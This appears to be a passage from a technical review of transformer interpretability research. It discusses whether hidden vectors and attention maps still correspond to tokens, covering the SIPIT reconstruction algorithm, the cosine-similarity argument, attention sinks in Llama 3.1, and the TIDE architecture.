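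The distance between two vectors is not a good measure of how much information they carry. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 4 bits, the smallest distance between vectors grew by 54% to 109%, although rounding can hardly make a model's vectors carry more information about its input.

The bigger problem for reading attention maps is that injectivity doesn't favour a position's own token. The vector at position 50 is the last vector of the text up to that point, so by the theorem it determines all fifty tokens, not just token 50. Being able to recover token 50 from that vector is therefore not enough to say that the position stands for token 50.

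The theorem also does not establish how much each token contributed, and a later layer may be unable to use a difference that exists mathematically. Attention heads multiply a vector by learned matrices, much as a linear probe does. The probes' failure at "Wars" is therefore better evidence than injectivity of what the next layer can easily read, although a head could have learned directions for names that a general probe missed.

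### Reconstructing a prompt with SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, which reconstructs a text from its hidden vectors. It needs the vectors at every position of one layer, along with the model itself, and works from left to right:

1. Start with an empty text.
2. Add a candidate token to the text recovered so far, run the model, and compare the new vector with the observed one at that position.
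3. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise try another candidate, using gradients to choose a promising one.

For a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, this takes at most $T\times V$ trials. It also tolerates noise in the observed vector if the noise is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small and took 28 seconds per text on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. An older method, which uses gradients to search for a whole prompt at once, recovered none of the texts. SIPIT also recovered every token in 50 texts of 10 tokens each from Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits. It tried about 270 candidates per token on average, or 0.21% of the vocabulary.

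SIPIT succeeds where the linear probes fail because it uses the preceding words as well as the vector. By the time it reaches "Wars", it has recovered all the words before it, so it can reproduce their influence exactly and only has to find the word that accounts for the rest of the vector. The probe receives a single vector without context. Perfect reconstruction is therefore compatible with erasure, and it doesn't mean that a word can be read directly from the vector at its position.

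Nikolaou and colleagues don't demonstrate in practice that the last vector alone is enough to recover the whole text. The ICLR 2026 version of their paper leaves an efficient algorithm for that to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the last-layer vectors at all positions and describes efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. Nikolaou and colleagues are right that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". But attribution requires knowing whether the model used the information, and injectivity can't show that.

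### Does falling resemblance mean lost identity?

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, argue that tokens lose their identity by about the middle layers. They wanted to study how language models represent abstraction, for example whether an attention head links "Labradoodle" to "dog". They gave up on using attention maps after testing whether the vectors in later layers still correspond to words.

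Their main evidence is that the cosine similarity between a token's hidden vector and its original embedding "dropped substantially" by the middle layers. They give no figures for the drop, but even a precise figure would not establish their conclusion, because cosine measures only similarity. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues could still recover most tokens after this similarity had fallen.

In a decoder, the cosine can fall for several reasons. Take GPT-2 Medium again, with an embedding of length 3.1 and a context part of length 9.7 at the top of the model. If the two were at right angles, the cosine between the embedding and their sum would be

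$$\frac{3.1}{\sqrt{3.1^2+9.7^2}}\approx 0.30 ,$$

although the embedding would still be there, unchanged, in directions that the context left alone. Now suppose the two parts have a cosine of −0.35, the value reported for that model. The cosine between the embedding and the sum then falls to about −0.03. In this case the added vector has cancelled the embedding along its own direction, which comes closer to a real loss. Even so, earlier layers could have copied the word's information into other directions before the cancellation. A low cosine alone can't distinguish a word that the context has diluted from one that the model has removed or re-encoded.

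They also observed that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the scores that determine the attention weights. This shows that a map isn't trustworthy just because it looks sensible. But it isn't evidence about deep layers in particular. A head that always attends to the previous word produces the same diagonal whatever the words are, and would do so even in the first layer, where every vector does stand for a single token.

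Judging whether a map looks structured is also subjective. A stronger test would use the method of Clark and colleagues, who compared the largest weights with grammatical annotations. If a head still linked objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy after the shuffling, its accuracy would not depend on the words. The other half of *LLMs Explain't*, on predicting the properties of words from their embeddings, does include controls of this kind. On one dataset, the method scored 0.25 with the real properties and 0.10 with shuffled ones, out of a maximum possible 0.27.

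Abdelhalim and colleagues also argue that attention mixes the vectors and that the feed-forward layers and normalisation then change them non-linearly. The first reason is correct, but how much it matters depends on the amount of mixing, which they don't measure. The second is weaker than they suggest, because a non-linear function can preserve all the information in its input, as the injectivity theorem illustrates. Their advice not to treat attention maps from deep layers as relations between words is still reasonable, but the measurements of contribution support it better than falling resemblance does.

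### Attention to the first token as a brake on mixing

Large decoders often direct most of their attention to the first token, usually a special token that marks the beginning of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that the sink serves to limit how much information from different positions mixes.

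They counted the heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, in three sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The first position in a decoder can attend only to itself, so a special token that is always placed there has the same vector in every text and can't contain information about any word. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the value vectors at the first position are also much shorter than those at other positions. A head that attends to the first position therefore adds almost nothing to the attending token's vector, which the residual connection carries forward nearly unchanged. This resembles the "no-op" that Clark and colleagues proposed for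 [SEP] in BERT.

Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by the same gradient as Hidden Token Attribution, the sensitivity of a hidden vector to an input embedding. They prove an upper limit on it, treating the attention weights as fixed:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{routes from } i \text{ to } j}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(l)} .$$

Here $\bar\alpha^{(l)}$ is the attention weight on the route's step through layer $l$, summed over the heads, with an extra amount for the residual connection if the route stays at the same position. The constant $C$ bounds how much any layer can amplify a change. The sum runs over the same routes as rollout, so a calculation like rollout's limits how large the gradients can be.

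A sink reduces the weight on every route that moves between ordinary words. If each head along a route gives 80% of its attention to the first token, the other words share 20%, and a route that moves between words three times has 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%, of the weight it would have without the sink. The limit may be far above the actual sensitivity because it is multiplied by $C$ once for each layer, which gives a factor of over 4 billion when $C=2$ and there are 32 layers.

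To test the idea in a trained model, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they left out the special first token, as their account predicts, but leaving out the token may also damage the model in other ways. In small models they had trained with the special token always first, removing it made the sink disappear and raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. A model that has largely stopped working may mix information between words more for reasons unrelated to the sink's normal purpose.

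Their training experiments avoid this problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the texts. Hardly any sinks formed with texts of 128 tokens, while longer texts produced many more, and all the models reached similar prediction errors. Longer texts contain more tokens to mix, so this result supports the idea that sinks act as a brake on mixing. The result also fits a simpler explanation, in which sinks receive a head's attention when the head is inactive. One head in Gemma's first layer acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the special token. No mixing has happened before that layer, so the head may just be inactive. The two explanations are hard to separate because an inactive head also adds no mixing.

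The attention weights of a large decoder are a poor measure of how much its positions mix. A position that puts 80% of its attention on the first token mostly keeps what it had, although the attention map suggests that it is filling up with that token. Rollout, which already favours a decoder's first tokens, makes the error worse. With such a sink in every layer, rollout would pass 40% of the remaining score to the first token at each layer. After 32 layers, all other tokens together would keep 0.6<sup>32</sup> of the score, less than a ten-millionth, but this figure doesn't measure how much information from the words survives.

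### Supplying the token again at every layer

If deep layers have trouble using a position's own token, one remedy is to supply that token to them again. In May 2026, Jaiswal and colleagues at Apple built this into a decoder design called TIDE. They note that current models already do the same with positional information, supplying it again in every attention layer.

The first experiment looked for cases where a standard model barely distinguishes two tokens. It placed pairs such as "their" and "there", "1847" and "1851", or "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" in otherwise identical sentences and measured the distance between the two hidden vectors in a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters. The distance stayed close to zero through most of the layers and grew only near the end. For numbers, it remained small even there.

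Such near-collisions are compatible with injectivity, which requires only that the distance isn't exactly zero. They can still limit what the model computes. Suppose two vectors lie a distance $\delta$ apart and the feed-forward layer can stretch distances by at most a factor $L$. If the ideal outputs for the two tokens lie $C$ apart, then for at least one of them the error is no smaller than

$$\frac{C-L\delta}{2}.$$

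With $\delta=0.5$, $L=4$ and $C=10$, the two outputs are at most 2 apart, so at least one of them misses its target by 4 or more. This holds no matter how many units the feed-forward layer has.

The measured distances need some caution, because a small distance matters less if the vectors are short. In many sentences, the same words are also likely to follow either of two years, so it may be efficient for a decoder to treat the years alike when the difference doesn't affect its predictions.

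TIDE adds several tables, each with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. At each layer, a small router computes weights from the current hidden vector and uses them to mix the table entries for the position's token. With $v$ for the token and $M_k(v)$ for its entry in table $k$, the layer computes

$$h^{l}=\tilde h^{l}+\mathrm{FFN}(\tilde h^{l})+\sum_{k}a_k^{l}\,M_k(v),$$

leaving out the normalisation. The router's weights $a_k^{l}$ add up to 1, but one of the options is a vector of zeros, so the router can switch the addition off. The entries themselves don't depend on the context, however much the hidden vector has mixed.

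In the 1-billion-parameter model, TIDE increased the distances between the paired tokens, mostly from the middle layers upwards. It also improved prediction, especially for rare tokens. With eight tables, prediction error fell by 9.0% for the rarest tenth of tokens and by 2.4% for the most common tenth. With 24 tables, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 63.7%. More than two-fifths of that gain came from one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, on which a smaller version of TIDE had done slightly worse than the standard model.

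These gains could mean that deep layers lack access to the token, or that rare tokens have poor embeddings from the start. A token that appears once in 120 million would occur only about 1,660 times in the 200 billion training tokens, which may be too few to learn a good embedding. TIDE gives each token more parameters and more ways to learn them, which would help rare tokens even if depth caused no loss of token information. Comparing TIDE with a model that receives the same tables only at the input would separate the two effects.

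The router's behaviour at least partly fits the second explanation. In the last layer, it gives the zero vector 53% of the weight for the rarest tokens and 89% for the most common. So the model makes little use of a second copy of common tokens in that layer, either because the first copy is still readable or because predicting the next word no longer requires the token.

TIDE makes a position's own token easier to recover at every depth, but it doesn't remove what other tokens have added. If a head at layer 20 attended to "Wars", the vector there would contain a fresh copy of "Wars" and the information about *Star Wars* that earlier layers had added, and the attention weight would not show which of the two the head used.
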